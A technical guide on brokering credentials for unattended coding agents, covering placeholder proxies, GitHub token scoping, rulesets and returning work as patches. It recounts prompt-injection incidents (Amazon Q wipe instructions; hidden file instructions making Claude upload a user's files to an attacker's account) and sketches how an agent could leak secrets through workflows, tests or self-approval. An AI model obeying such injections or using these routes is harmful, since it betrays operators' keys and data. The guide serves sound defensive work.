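OpenAI's hosted sandboxes use placeholder replacement. The operator stores the key in a vault, and the sandbox gets an environment variable containing a placeholder. For the replacement to work, the program must send the placeholder unchanged in a header, over HTTPS, to a host listed by its exact name. These vault secrets are not available in sandboxes that developers host themselves, and OpenAI recommends an external broker for those. OpenAI also notes that fetching a key from a secrets manager and putting it in the environment still exposes it to the agent's code.

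Deleting a credential from a vault does not revoke it with the service that issued it or stop a running session. An operator who finds that an agent misused a GitHub token overnight has to stop the session and revoke the token at GitHub.

### Keys that exist only during set-up

Codex cloud, OpenAI's hosted service for coding tasks, withholds secrets from the agent instead of brokering their use. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, only set-up scripts can read the secrets, and Codex removes them before the agent starts. Ordinary environment variables remain for the whole task, so the agent can read a key stored as one by mistake.

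This arrangement suits the registry token in the example job. The set-up script downloads the private packages with the token, and the agent then works with the downloaded copies. The arrangement does not help with a service the agent has to call during the run, because the secret is gone by then.

A set-up script can still expose a secret to the agent. Codex discards variables that the script exports but keeps files, and OpenAI suggests writing to `~/.bashrc` to preserve a setting. If the script writes the registry token to `~/.bashrc` or `.npmrc`, the agent can read it. Codex also caches the finished container for up to 12 hours, and in business accounts everyone with access to the environment shares that cache.

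Installing unfamiliar packages during set-up is also dangerous. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains that set-up scripts have full internet access, while the agent has none by default. A malicious install script like the one in the s1ngularity attack could therefore read the secrets and send them out. Disabling install scripts while the secrets are present removes most of this risk.

### Requests that need more than substitution

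Substitution works when a program sends the key itself, but signed requests to Amazon's cloud don't contain the secret key. The program uses the key to calculate a signature from the contents of the request, and Amazon repeats the calculation to check it. A program that has only a placeholder calculates the wrong signature, and substituting text in the request can't correct it.

The broker can instead discard the bad signature and sign the request again with the real key. NVIDIA's *AWS SigV4 Credential Signing* describes this for OpenShell, and Claude Code's proxy does the same. Claude Code recognises such a request by the placeholder for the access key's public identifier, so the operator has to mask both the identifier and the secret. If they mask only the secret, Amazon rejects the request. Re-signing does not work for some requests, including streaming uploads and presigned links, whose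 web addresses contain a signature. Claude Code's proxy refuses these if they were signed with a placeholder.

The same difficulty affects programs that use a secret in their own calculations. For instance, a payment service may sign its notifications, and the receiving program needs a secret to check the signatures. 21st.dev, which offers a toolkit for building agents, advises developers to use ordinary environment variables in such cases, but this gives the agent the real secret. OpenAI recommends a safer approach, in which the application outside the sandbox keeps the credential and the agent requests the calculation through a tool. An invented secret is often enough for tests.

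Having a proxy replace a placeholder with the real credential fails for database connections for two reasons. Most database drivers ignore web proxies, and many databases check a password without the client sending it, so the proxy has no password to replace. In Claude Code's sandbox, a driver that ignores the proxy cannot connect even to an allowed host. Anthropic's workaround is to run the command outside the sandbox with the operator's full access, and to have the operator approve each run. Nobody can approve runs overnight, so a local test database or a tool outside the sandbox with a fixed set of queries is better.

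Some company services require a client certificate, which identifies the caller while the encrypted connection is being set up. The program must prove that it has the matching private key, and a broker that decrypts the connection cannot pass this proof on to the service. OpenShell can let such a connection through without decrypting it, using `tls: skip`, but this also turns off placeholder replacement for that service and requires the private key to be in the sandbox. In principle, a broker could hold the certificate and private key and present the certificate on its own connection to the service.

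Other services expect the key in the body of a request or in the web address. OpenShell replaces placeholders in addresses, and in text bodies if the operator turns on `request_body_credential_rewrite`. It has a similar option for WebSocket messages, which travel over a connection that stays open. If a program compresses or encodes the body before sending it, a simple text search will not find the placeholder.

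Programs that ignore proxy settings never reach the broker. Anthropic gives the example of `fetch()` in Node.js, which connects directly unless the operator sets `NODE_USE_ENV_PROXY=1` in version 24 or later. If the sandbox has no other route out, the connection fails. If it has one, the program sends the placeholder straight to the service and the login fails. The key is safe, but the program has bypassed the allowlist. Redirecting all traffic to the broker at the network level prevents both the failures and the bypass.

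Logging in from inside the sandbox exposes a new credential, because the service replies with a new token and a broker that searches only for existing keys will let it through. Docker avoids this for several agents by running the login on the host. However, a set-up file can turn this protection off with `passthrough: true`, and Docker does not offer the protection for agents packaged by third parties. Operators using those agents should supply an API key if the service accepts one. The same problem arises whenever a brokered credential can create further tokens, which is another reason not to give the job such a credential.

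### Which failures expose the real key

Some brokers check for misdirected placeholders. According to Earendil Works' *Secrets Handling*, its Gondolin sandbox blocks any request that would send a placeholder to a host not approved to receive the key. OpenShell rejects any request containing a placeholder it cannot resolve, which keeps even the placeholder out of the service's logs.

| Failure | Result | Real key exposed |
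| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code's proxy cannot decrypt traffic | The service gets the placeholder and refuses the login | No |
| The agent sends the placeholder to an unapproved host | The broker blocks it, or the host gets a worthless value | No |
| An unattended Docker sandbox lacks approval for a third party's credential rule | The sandbox starts without the credential | No |
| The operator masks a credential file on macOS | Commands cannot read the file | No |
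| The operator masks only half of an Amazon key pair | Amazon rejects the request | No |
| A masking pattern matches nothing, under default settings on Linux | Commands can read the real file | Yes |
| Somebody logs in inside the sandbox | The sandbox stores a real token | Yes |
| A set-up script saves a secret to a file | The agent can read the file | Yes |
| The list of approved hosts is too wide | A service that should not have the key receives it | Yes, to that service |
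| The broker replaces a placeholder in a public comment | The comment contains the real key | Yes, to everyone |
| A service repeats the key and the broker does not clean the reply | The agent sees the key | Yes |

The safe failures are usually easy to notice, because a login fails or a file won't open. Most of the unsafe ones don't interrupt the job, so a successful run is poor evidence that the broker is set up correctly.

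### How well Tracekit Box has held up in tests

Tracekit Box combines a broker with a strict sandbox and a signed log. Each job runs in a small virtual machine with no network card, so all traffic must go through a program on the host. The agent's changes come back as a patch, which the software checks file by file before writing anything to the operator's project. A separate program, which the agent cannot reach, approves and signs a record of each connection, each file change and each command that the host starts. If that program stops responding, the sandbox blocks further actions.

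Ghosh reports that all 13 end-to-end checks passed on 26 October 2026, in 28.5 seconds. Two of them test the broker directly. In one, a test server received the real value while the variable in the sandbox contained only the placeholder. In the other, a command put the placeholder in a different header, and the broker blocked the request. The other 11 cover routes such as the cloud metadata address and a `.env` file in the project. Each check tests one representative case, so a pass does not rule out a less obvious variant.

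Fuzzing looks for those variants by feeding a program large numbers of odd or malformed inputs. Ghosh wrote 15 fuzz tests and has fixed all nine faults they uncovered, six of which were in the part that handles connections and secrets.

The most serious fault could have sent a real secret to the wrong host. Inside an encrypted connection to an approved host, a request could name a second host in its opening line, and the broker would add the real secret and forward the request without checking the second name. The connection still led to the approved host, so the secret would have leaked only if a server there had passed the request on to the second host. The signed log would have recorded only the approved host. Other faults let the agent see parts of a secret in a reply. An operator who writes a short script to replace tokens could easily make similar mistakes, so an existing, tested broker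 is usually safer.

Ghosh acknowledges that nobody has put a capable agent in the sandbox and told it to escape, and that the evaluation did not measure the broker's speed. The first release runs the virtual machine software Firecracker without the extra confinement that Firecracker's developers provide. It controls which hosts the agent contacts but not what the agent sends them, so an approved service that fetches web addresses for its users, such as the Go language's package proxy, could pass data on to an attacker.

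Several default settings don't suit overnight work. The sandbox stops after one hour and each command after 30 minutes, so the operator has to raise both limits. A request to a host outside the allowlist fails if no one approves it within two minutes.

### Checking Tracekit Box against its competitors

Ghosh's comparison with other products is out of date or wrong about how they handle credentials, the point that matters most here. It groups four sandboxes together (E2B, microsandbox, NVIDIA's OpenShell and Anthropic's sandbox runtime) and marks the whole group as not keeping keys out of the sandbox. Ghosh also writes that, as far as is known, none of them lets an agent use credentials held outside the sandbox.

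Current documentation contradicts this for three of the four. In OpenShell, the agent gets a placeholder that works only for the hosts, ports and paths the operator has authorised. E2B's *Injecting secrets into requests* describes a proxy that adds stored secrets to matching HTTPS requests as they leave the sandbox. microsandbox's *Secrets* describes placeholders that the software replaces at the network boundary for allowed hosts.

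Claude Code builds its sandbox on the sandbox runtime package and can mask credentials, but it is unclear whether the package masks them when an operator runs it alone.

The comparison gives the group partial credit for failing closed, which seems fair for OpenShell. OpenShell refuses to start if it cannot enforce its basic file restrictions, and it rejects requests with placeholders it cannot resolve. But by default, it logs requests that break the operator's rules on methods and paths and still forwards them. On keeping keys out, Ghosh says the entries describe typical deployments, and vendors change these products often, so some of the features may be newer than the comparison.

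Ghosh's broader claim, that Tracekit Box's contribution is to combine features that each already existed in other systems, is more modest and holds up better. An operator who only wants to keep keys out of the sandbox has several alternatives to Tracekit Box. Its signed record and file-by-file control over changes are stronger reasons to choose it.

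## Giving the agent access to the code repository

The repository credential is usually the only one in an overnight job that needs write access, because the agent delivers its work by pushing a branch and opening a pull request. The model key is used only to send requests, and the registry token only to download packages. A push often starts a build pipeline that has its own secrets, so its effects can extend beyond the repository.

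### How a push reaches other secrets

GitHub's build service, GitHub Actions, runs builds described in workflow files, which are stored in the repository under `.github/workflows`. An event such as a push starts a build. According to Microsoft's *Manage secrets in GitHub*, a workflow can read a stored secret only if it explicitly includes that secret.

That offers little protection against someone who can edit the workflow. Until GitHub introduced new restrictions in June, a workflow ran from the file in the commit that triggered it, so an attacker with repository access could change the file and run malicious code (GitHub, 2026). Without those restrictions, an agent could add a step that sends the deployment key to an outside address and push the change to a new branch. The build would start at once, hours before anyone reviewed the pull request.

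The agent may be able to read a workflow's secrets without editing the workflow file. Many workflows run the project's tests, and an agent that fixes tests must be free to change them. A changed test can read any secret that the workflow passes to the step that runs it.

None of the sandbox's limits apply to the build machine. In March, GitHub (2026) acknowledged that its hosted build machines have unrestricted outbound network access and that secrets apply to a whole repository or organisation. It plans to tie secrets to particular branches and workflows, so that a modified workflow no longer receives them. It also plans to stop letting everyone with write access manage secrets. A later GitHub post about the changes it had made includes a network firewall for builds, but only as a technical preview that logs traffic without blocking it.

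### The Amazon Q incident

In July 2025, an attacker stole an access token for the public GitHub repository of the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. The attacker took the token from an automated build. CodeBuild, a service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, could run code from a stranger's pull request, and that code could copy the token from the build machine's memory (AWS, 2025).

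The build for the Amazon Q extension needed a token to fetch code from the repository, but the token it used could also write to the repository. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) calls the token "inappropriately scoped". An attacker used it to commit malicious code containing instructions for the assistant to wipe the computer almost to its factory state and delete cloud resources. The release process automatically included this code in version 1.84.0, which was available from 17 to 19 July, according to TechTarget's *What Amazon Q prompt injection reveals about AI security*.

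AWS found that a syntax error had kept the code from running. A person claiming to have written it said they had disabled it on purpose. AWS revoked the token and released a clean version.

No coding agent stole this token, but an overnight agent's branch is much like the attacker's pull request, because both are unreviewed code that a build machine may run. AWS warns that such code can access anything the build environment can. It advises against automatically building pull requests from untrusted contributors, and recommends removing write permission from build credentials unless they absolutely need it. A read-only token would have given the attacker only a copy of code that was already public.

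Matt Moore, chief technology officer of the security company Chainguard, told TechTarget that strong branch protections, enforced signed commits or credential federation (temporary credentials in place of stored ones) might have prevented the attack. Branch protection seems the most relevant to an overnight agent because it can stop a valid token from changing the release branch directly, unless the token's account is exempt.

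Filters on who can start a build can also fail. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (January 2026) described a flaw in four AWS-managed repositories, which used a text pattern to recognise trusted account numbers. The pattern was unanchored, so it also matched longer numbers that contained a trusted one. Researchers found that an outsider could obtain a matching number and gain administrative permissions.

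### Comparing the credentials

GitHub offers several credentials that can push code. The table also includes Anthropic's hosted proxy, which puts extra limits on an existing GitHub connection.

| Credential | Repositories reached | Actions allowed | Expiry | Revocation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator's `gh` login token | All that the operator can reach | Everything the operator can do within the token's broad scopes | No fixed date | The operator withdraws the tool's authorisation, which ends all its tokens |
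| Fine-grained personal token | Selected repositories of one owner, plus read access to all public ones | Separate permissions for code, pull requests, workflows and more | Up to a year, or never | The operator deletes the token |
| Deploy key | One | Git only, either reading or reading and writing | Never | A repository administrator deletes the key |
| App installation token | Selected repositories where the app is installed | The app's permissions, or fewer | One hour | A call to GitHub's API, or uninstalling the app |
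| Machine account | All that the account can reach | The account's role, narrowed by the token it uses | Depends on its key or token | An administrator removes the account, or someone deletes the key or token |
| Anthropic's GitHub proxy | Those attached to the session | Branch pushes and most API requests | Depends on the GitHub connection behind it | The operator revokes that connection |

The lifetimes come from GitHub's reference on credential types. GitHub also revokes personal tokens and login tokens if they go unused for a year or if someone pushes them to a public repository. The second safeguard would not help if an agent sent the token to a private server.

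**Fine-grained personal tokens** are the easiest way to limit an agent to one repository. GitHub (2022) introduced them because older tokens gave access to every repository their owner could reach. For the example job, the token needs write permission for `pull_requests` and for `contents`, which covers the code.

GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* has a ready-made link for creating a token that can update code and open a pull request. The link also selects `workflows`, the permission to edit workflow files, though its description advises removing that permission if the user doesn't need it. An operator who uses the link unchanged gives the agent a permission it should not have. Such links can also set the token's lifetime, which is 30 days by default. Adding `expires_in=1` shortens it to one day, which is enough for an overnight run.

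Write permission for `contents` covers pushing commits, creating tags and releases, and merging pull requests. A token meant only to push a branch can therefore also merge that branch, unless a repository rule prevents the merge.

Fine-grained tokens can't be used to contribute to a public project where the user is not a member, or to a repository where the user is an outside collaborator. They also can't access GitHub's own package registry. If the company keeps its private packages there, the job's registry token has to be an older "classic" token, and the operator should give it only the `read:packages` scope.

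**A deploy key** is an SSH key that GitHub attaches to one repository. It is read-only by default. GitHub's *Managing deploy keys* warns that a key with write access can perform the same actions as an organisation member with admin access. A deploy key never expires, and it keeps working after its creator leaves the project. It can't open a pull request, because GitHub's API does not accept SSH keys. It also has no separate permission for workflow files, so a repository rule has to protect them.

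**An app installation token** comes from a GitHub App, an identity that an organisation creates for a piece of software. The token can be limited to one repository and a few permissions, and it expires after one hour. During an overnight run, a process on the host therefore has to keep requesting new tokens, using a private key that must stay out of the sandbox. This takes more work to set up, but a stolen token works for an hour at most, and the agent's actions appear under the app's name.

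**A machine account** is an ordinary GitHub account that a person creates for automation. GitHub permits machine accounts but forbids creating accounts automatically. Only organisations can give such an account read-only access, because a personal repository gives every collaborator write access. Its main advantage is that repository rules can differ between it and the operator's own account.

### Hiding a credential does not narrow it

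With Docker's sandbox, an operator can protect a credential from theft and still give the agent far too much access. Docker's documentation suggests using the `gh auth token` command for the GitHub secret, which supplies the operator's ordinary login, as the previous section explained. A sample listing in the same documentation shows a stored secret that begins with `gho_`, the prefix GitHub uses for login tokens of this kind.

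The SSH signing program that Docker forwards into the sandbox has the same weakness. Forwarding gives users the same permissions on the remote server as on their own computer, which GitHub lists as an advantage. That is convenient on a server the developer controls, but in the sandbox it gives those permissions to an unattended agent.

Forwarding can also undermine signed commits, which are meant to show who made a change. Docker supports signing commits with the forwarded key, so the agent can sign its own commits as the operator. Blocking outbound SSH connections stops the agent from pushing over SSH, but it can still sign commits, which requires only the local socket, and push them with a token.

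An operator who needs SSH can forward a separate signing program that holds only a deploy key:

```bash
ssh-agent bash
ssh-add ~/.ssh/shop_deploy
```

The first command opens a shell with a new, empty signing program, and the second loads one key. A sandbox that uses this shell's `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` gets access to one repository instead of the operator's whole account. Running `ssh-add -l` inside the sandbox should list only that key.

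An operator can protect the repository token by storing a fine-grained one in Docker, which limits what the token can access and keeps the agent from reading it. If only one of these protections is possible, limiting the token's access is often the better choice. A thief could use the token until it expired, but only on one repository.

### Anthropic's hosted GitHub proxy

In Anthropic's hosted sessions, all GitHub traffic passes through a proxy that holds the operator's GitHub token. This route doesn't depend on the session's network settings, so restricting internet access doesn't block GitHub.

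The proxy also narrows what the agent can do with the token. As Anthropic documented it in November 2026, it has these limits:

- **Repositories.** It serves API requests only for repositories attached to the session. It also refuses downloads of source archives from any other repository, even a public one.
- **Tags.** It rejects pushes of anything other than a branch. This helps with projects that publish a release whenever someone pushes a tag.
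- **Deletions.** It rejects attempts to delete a branch.
- **GraphQL.** It refuses requests to GraphQL, the GitHub interface in which a program sends a query describing the data it wants. Supplying a separate token does not get around this.

The GraphQL limit makes `gh pr` and `gh issue` fail because they use that interface, so an agent that relies on them may finish the code but not open a pull request. The operator should tell the agent in the task instructions to use Claude's built-in GitHub tools or call the older REST interface with `gh api`. Anthropic doesn't explain the restriction, but a likely reason is that REST requests usually have the repository's name in the address, where a proxy can easily check it, while GraphQL requests have it inside the query.

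The current documentation states that the proxy does not limit which branches the agent can push to, and tells users to set branch rules on GitHub. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the October 2025 announcement, said that the proxy checked the contents of each Git interaction, for example to ensure that a push went only to the configured branch. Anthropic may have removed the check or changed the design. An operator who relies on the announcement could leave `main` open to direct pushes.

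GitHub repository rules are also useful for restricting tags and deletions. Anthropic describes the limits on these as restrictions on pushes, but GitHub's REST API can also create tags and delete branches. A repository rule covers both pushes and API requests.

Organisations that run Claude's cloud sessions on their own machines have to arrange this themselves. They can create a separate credential for each session or use Anthropic's proxy.

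### A working configuration

GitHub can enforce most of the limits for the example job through rulesets, which are sets of rules for branches, tags or pushes. The configuration below assumes that the agent has its own identity (an app or a machine account) and names its branches `agent/<task>`.

| Aim | Setting | Who is exempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One repository | A token for that repository, with write permission for `contents` and `pull_requests` only | Nobody |
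| New branches only | On all branches except `main` and `agent/**`, restrict creation, updates and deletion | Human developers |
| No releases | On all tags, restrict creation, updates and deletion | People who publish releases |
| Human review | On `main`, require a pull request with at least one approval, and block force pushes and deletion | Nobody |
| No changes to build workflows | No `workflows` permission, plus a push rule that blocks `.github/workflows/**/*` | Administrators, for the push rule only |
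| No build secrets for unreviewed code | Stop the agent's account from starting workflows | Not applicable |

**The agent's identity.** GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* explains that administrators can let certain roles, teams or apps bypass the rules. These exemptions depend on the account rather than the token, so if the operator can push directly to `main`, an agent with a token from the operator's account may be able to do so too. A limited token under the operator's account can be enough for other services, but a separate identity for the agent is much safer for repository access.

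A separate identity also prevents the agent from approving pull requests in the operator's name. A token with write permission for `pull_requests` can submit reviews, so an agent on the operator's account could approve a colleague's pull request as the operator. An attacker could also use an injected instruction to make the agent approve a stranger's change.

The agent can create its own branches and add commits to them, but it can't change anyone else's. It can also overwrite its branches from earlier nights, so the operator should merge or copy anything worth keeping. Git's force-push, which replaces a branch's history, can stay enabled on `agent/**` because the agent may need to tidy its commits.

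The GitHub ruleset should dismiss existing approvals when new commits arrive. Otherwise, the agent could add code after a person has approved the pull request. This can happen without an attack. With Anthropic's auto-fix feature, for example, Claude watches a pull request and pushes corrections when a test fails or a reviewer comments. GitHub can also require approval from someone other than the last person to push.

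Passing tests are weaker evidence than an approval. GitHub notes that anyone with write permission can set the result of any status check, so an agent could mark its own tests as passed. The example token lacks the separate `statuses` permission. A team that requires certain checks can also specify which app must report them.

**Workflow files.** If the token lacks the `workflows` permission, GitHub rejects any push from it that changes a workflow file. A push rule that restricts workflow files also blocks these changes, including those pushed with deploy keys. According to GitHub's *About rulesets*, push rules apply to every push, whatever the branch. *7 Cool Things You Can Do with GitHub Rulesets* (ghsioux, 2025) provides a ready-made rule that exempts administrators, and suggests similar rules for deployment scripts.

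Push rules are available only for private and internal repositories on the GitHub Team plan. A public project can instead name owners for its workflow files and require their approval before anyone merges changes to those files. This protects `main` but does not stop a modified workflow from running on the agent's branch, so withholding the `workflows` permission from the agent matters more in public projects.

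**Build secrets.** GitHub's *Workflow execution protections* describes a control, still in public preview, that sets who can start workflows and which events can trigger them. If the operator leaves the agent's account off the list, the agent's pushes won't start builds. The agent can still run the tests in its sandbox, and a person can start the full build after reading the code. Before a rule takes effect, the operator can use an evaluation mode to see which builds it would have blocked.

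If the team wants builds to run overnight, it can keep the secrets away from them in two ways:

- **Required approval.** The team can move secrets into an environment, a named group of settings in GitHub, and require a reviewer before a build can use them. The tests that need no secrets run overnight, and the rest wait until morning.
- **A fork.** The agent can work in a fork, which is a separate copy of the repository on GitHub. GitHub's *Secret types* states that workflows triggered by a pull request from a fork do not receive Actions secrets. The agent then needs no write access to the original repository at all.

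An important exception to the fork's protection is the `pull_request_target` event, which runs a workflow with the original repository's privileges. Attackers have often exploited workflows that use this event to run code from a fork, and GitHub advises projects not to use it. Since June 2026, GitHub's standard step for fetching code has blocked a fork's code in the most commonly exploited cases, but a workflow can turn off the block or fetch the code another way.

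GitHub also gives each build a `GITHUB_TOKEN` that expires when the job ends. Unreviewed code can use the token while the build runs. Read-only is a sensible default for it in the repository's Actions settings, although a workflow file can request write access.

TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) reports that in July GitHub began pausing suspicious workflow runs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them in a signed-in web session. An agent with only a token could not give that approval. But GitHub has not disclosed how it chooses which runs to pause, so an operator can't count on it to pause a particular run.

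Rulesets are not available for private repositories on GitHub's free plan. There, a token that can push a branch can also change `main`, so the operator should use a patch instead of giving the agent a token.

### Returning the work as a patch

An agent doesn't need a repository credential if the host fetches the code before the run and collects the changes afterwards. The agent edits its copy and leaves a patch, a text file that lists every changed line. The host checks the patch, applies it to a clean copy and pushes the result. The agent cannot change a branch, comment on a bug report or start a build, even if it tries to follow an injected instruction to do so.

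The host must not trust the agent's copy of the repository. In the minimal container described earlier, the agent can write to the whole project folder, including `.git`. Git can run hooks and programs named in its settings, so even a normally harmless command like `git status` in that folder could run the agent's code under the operator's account. The agent should create the patch inside the sandbox. The host should then check that the patch is an ordinary file, not a link to something on the host, and copy out only that file.

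The operator can then examine the patch in a fresh clone, starting from the same commit as the agent:

```bash
git apply --check job.patch
git apply --index job.patch
git diff --cached --name-only --no-renames
git diff --cached
```

The first command checks that the patch applies cleanly, and the second applies it without committing. The third lists every changed file, and the fourth shows the changes. The host should have a current version of Git, because recent updates fixed six security flaws, including some in the handling of binary patches.

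Some files need extra attention because they can run code. Tracekit Box, the sandbox with a signed log, requires explicit consent before a patch can change build workflows, Git settings, editor tasks or credential files. It rejects patches that Git would interpret differently from its own parser. It builds the result in a scratch area without the operator's Git settings, so none of the operator's filters or hooks run on the agent's files. Before writing anything, it checks again that the operator's files have not changed.

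Ghosh's published list of sensitive files doesn't include `package.json` or agent instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md`. A job that upgrades a library has to change `package.json`, so blocking changes to it would be impractical, but the file can also define scripts that run during installation. The operator should read the agent's changes before installing packages, running the tests or opening the folder in an editor.

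The operator should also read the patch before pushing it. A build started from the operator's account gets the secrets that account's builds normally get, and the rule that excludes the agent's account does not apply to it. An operator who prefers to review on GitHub can have the host push the patch through the agent's limited identity instead.

The patch has practical drawbacks. The agent can't see the results of builds on GitHub or respond to review comments overnight. A plain patch also combines the agent's commits into one change, which makes a large upgrade harder to review. The host has to save the patch even if the run fails partway, or the night's work may be lost when the sandbox is deleted.

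For one developer with one overnight job, these drawbacks are usually minor, and using the patch takes less work than setting up several rulesets and a second account. A team that runs agents every night will probably prefer pull requests, because colleagues can review them in the usual place and the agent can correct its work when a build fails. Its best credential is an app installation token if someone can maintain the app. Otherwise, a machine account with a fine-grained token is a reasonable choice.

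## Limiting what a usable credential can do

An agent that cannot read a key can still do harm with it, because the broker adds the key to any request that fits its rules. The operator can limit that harm by narrowing the key's scope, restricting which addresses can receive it and which kinds of request the broker forwards, and making the key expire.

### The four limits

| Limit | Who enforces it | Example from the overnight job | Still works if someone steals the key |
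| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | The service that issued the key | The GitHub token opens one repository | Yes |
| Destination | The sandbox's network and the broker | The registry token goes only to the company's registry | No |
| Method and content | The broker | The agent can download packages but not upload them | No |
| Time | The service that issued the key | The GitHub token stops working after an hour | Yes |

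Limiting a key's scope and lifetime should come first, because a thief who copies the key will use it from another computer, where the operator's network rules and broker have no effect.

The other two limits are useful because scopes are often coarse. On GitHub, for example, the permission to push a branch also covers merging a pull request. A broker can forward the push but refuse the merge.

Kenney and colleagues recommend separate identities for reading and writing. For example, the agent could use a read-only GitHub token all night, and the host could supply a write token only once the work is ready.

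### Restricting requests at the broker

A broker that decrypts traffic can check the method and path of each request. The method, such as `GET` or `POST`, specifies the type of action requested, and the path is the part of the web address after the host name. *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes* (Loganathan, 2026) describes a commercial broker with rules of this kind. One example rule adds a GitHub token only to requests for `/user` or for paths that begin with `/repos/`. This rule is still broad because it covers every repository the token can open.

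For the example job, four rules would cover GitHub:

```
GET   github.com       /company/shop.git/info/refs
POST  github.com       /company/shop.git/git-upload-pack
POST  github.com       /company/shop.git/git-receive-pack
POST  api.github.com   /repos/company/shop/pulls
```

The first three rules let Git fetch and push code, and the last lets the agent open a pull request. Git names its operations from the server's side, so `git-upload-pack` is a download for the agent. It also uses `POST`, so a rule that allowed only `GET` would stop the agent from fetching code. The `git-receive-pack` rule allows a push to any branch, because the branch name is in the body of the request, so GitHub's own rules still have to protect `main`.

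A path rule can fail when the broker and the server interpret an address differently. If a rule blocks `/admin` and the server treats `/Admin` as the same page, a case-sensitive broker will let a request for `/Admin` through. Docker changed its path matching in November to ignore case, and told users to review any rule that relied on it. A list of allowed paths is safer than a list of blocked ones because it rejects unexpected spellings. The operator should also check that the broker enforces its rules, since OpenShell, for one, only logs violations by default.

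A server can respond to a request by redirecting the program to a different address, and a broker that follows the redirect without checking it might send the key there too. Kenney and colleagues recommend blocking redirects that would move a credential this way.

Checking the content of requests is harder. The broker can require a pull request to have a title and a branch name, but it cannot easily detect encoded customer data in the description. A limit on request size helps against bulk copying but won't stop the theft of a key, which usually fits in a few hundred characters.

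### What an allowlist entry permits

An allowlist entry for a web address lets the agent use every function available there, unless another rule blocks some of them. Anthropic learned this from a flaw that an outside party reported in Claude Cowork. The sandbox's network filter allowed traffic to Anthropic's API because Cowork needs it to reach the model, but that API also accepts file uploads.

In the reported case, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the folder. The filter allowed the upload because it went to an approved address, and the files ended up in the attacker's Anthropic account.

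The filter checked where the request was going but not whose account it would use. A stricter list of allowed addresses would not have helped, because legitimate requests went to the same address. Anthropic now suggests treating an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", not just an approved destination.

Anthropic fixed the flaw with a proxy that forwards a request to Anthropic's API only if the request carries the session's own token, so it rejects an attacker's key. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. It runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from one sent by any other customer. After the fix, an injected instruction may still cause an upload, but the files go to the user's own account.

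Replacing headers on the host has much the same effect in the minimal container. Each container has its own socket, so the broker can identify the job that sent a request and add the keys for that job.

But the broker has to remove every credential the agent supplies. A flaw in Docker's proxy, published in October, let a sandbox supply a second credential. According to stack.watch's collection of vulnerability records, *Docker Sandboxes Docker Sandboxes*, the proxy removed it only if it recognised the credential's value. Some services could then have accepted the attacker's credential and stored the agent's data in the attacker's account.

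Before adding an address to the allowlist, the operator should find out what else it offers. For the example job, the answers might look like this:

| Address | What the job needs | What else is available there | Narrower rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider's API | Replies from the model | File storage in any customer's account | Allow only the path for model replies, with the operator's key |
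| GitHub | Fetching and pushing code in one repository, and opening a pull request | Public comments, public snippets, and pushes to strangers' repositories | Allow only the four requests listed above |
| Package registry | Downloads | Uploads with anybody's token | Allow only `GET` and `HEAD` |

The registry rule also blocks `npm audit`, which uses `POST` to check packages for known flaws, so the operator may want to run that check in the morning. Downloads can still carry some data out, because the agent can put data in the URL it requests. If the registry is the company's own, that URL normally reaches only the company's logs.

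### A flaw that redirected approved keys

The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) describes a flaw in Docker Sandboxes, CVE-2026-136998, that let a third party change which addresses received an operator's key. The flaw involved kits, which are packaged configurations for running an agent. A kit lists the credentials the agent needs and the domains that should receive them. Docker asks the operator to approve this list the first time they use a third party's kit, and saves the answer.

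Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, found that Docker saved the approved domains but never checked them again. When the agent made a request, the proxy looked only for an approval under the service's name, such as Anthropic. It then sent the real key to whatever domains the current version of the kit listed.

Kennedy tested this with a dummy key. The approved kit sent the key only to `api.anthropic.com`. Kennedy then replaced the kit with a version that named a test server and created a new sandbox. Docker showed no prompt, and its proxy delivered the dummy key to the test server. The approval still applied even though Kennedy had deleted the original sandbox.

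A malicious update could also add an attacker's server to the network allowlist without prompting the operator. Both limits on where the key could be sent therefore depended on a file that the kit's author could change. A narrowly scoped key would still have reduced the damage, because the service that issued the key enforces its scope. Operators would have had trouble noticing the theft, because Docker's log recorded an allowed connection but not that the proxy had added a key.

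The flaw affected every version from 0.43.0, released on 15 September, until Docker fixed it in 0.55.0 on 30 November. Thirteen built-in integrations used the same code, including those for OpenAI, GitHub and Google, though Kennedy tested only Anthropic's. By 1 December, nobody had reported an attack that used the flaw. It is unclear whether Docker's cloud sandboxes ever had the same problem.

Kennedy scores the flaw's severity at 6.9 and Docker scores it at 5.6 on the current version of CVSS, the standard ten-point scale for vulnerabilities. They disagree about whether to count harm to the account behind a stolen key. That account is the main thing at risk for an operator, so Kennedy's score seems closer to the practical danger. However, an attacker needs control of a kit that the operator has already approved.

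Version 0.55.0 enforces the approved destinations for both API keys and OAuth logins, according to PCQuest. *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that the new version treats an approval with no destinations as missing. An operator who wrote approvals by hand should check that each one lists its domains, or the next overnight job may start without its key.

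Upgrading does not secure a key that has already leaked. Anyone who gave a key to a third party's kit between 15 September and the upgrade should consider replacing it, and should look for unexplained charges or repository activity.

Pinning the kit would have prevented the silent change. Docker describes its current kit format as an ordinary container image that users can pin. An operator can specify the image's digest, a fingerprint calculated from its contents, and a changed kit will no longer match it. A name such as `latest` doesn't provide this protection. Docker's built-in agents now come from kits published under `latest`, so they can also change from one night to the next, although Docker controls those updates.

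Docker documents that kits in its older version 1 format receive the credentials they declare without any saved approval. The new check on approved destinations may therefore have no effect on them. An operator should read such a kit before using it, or choose one in a newer format.

### Keeping the broker small and up to date

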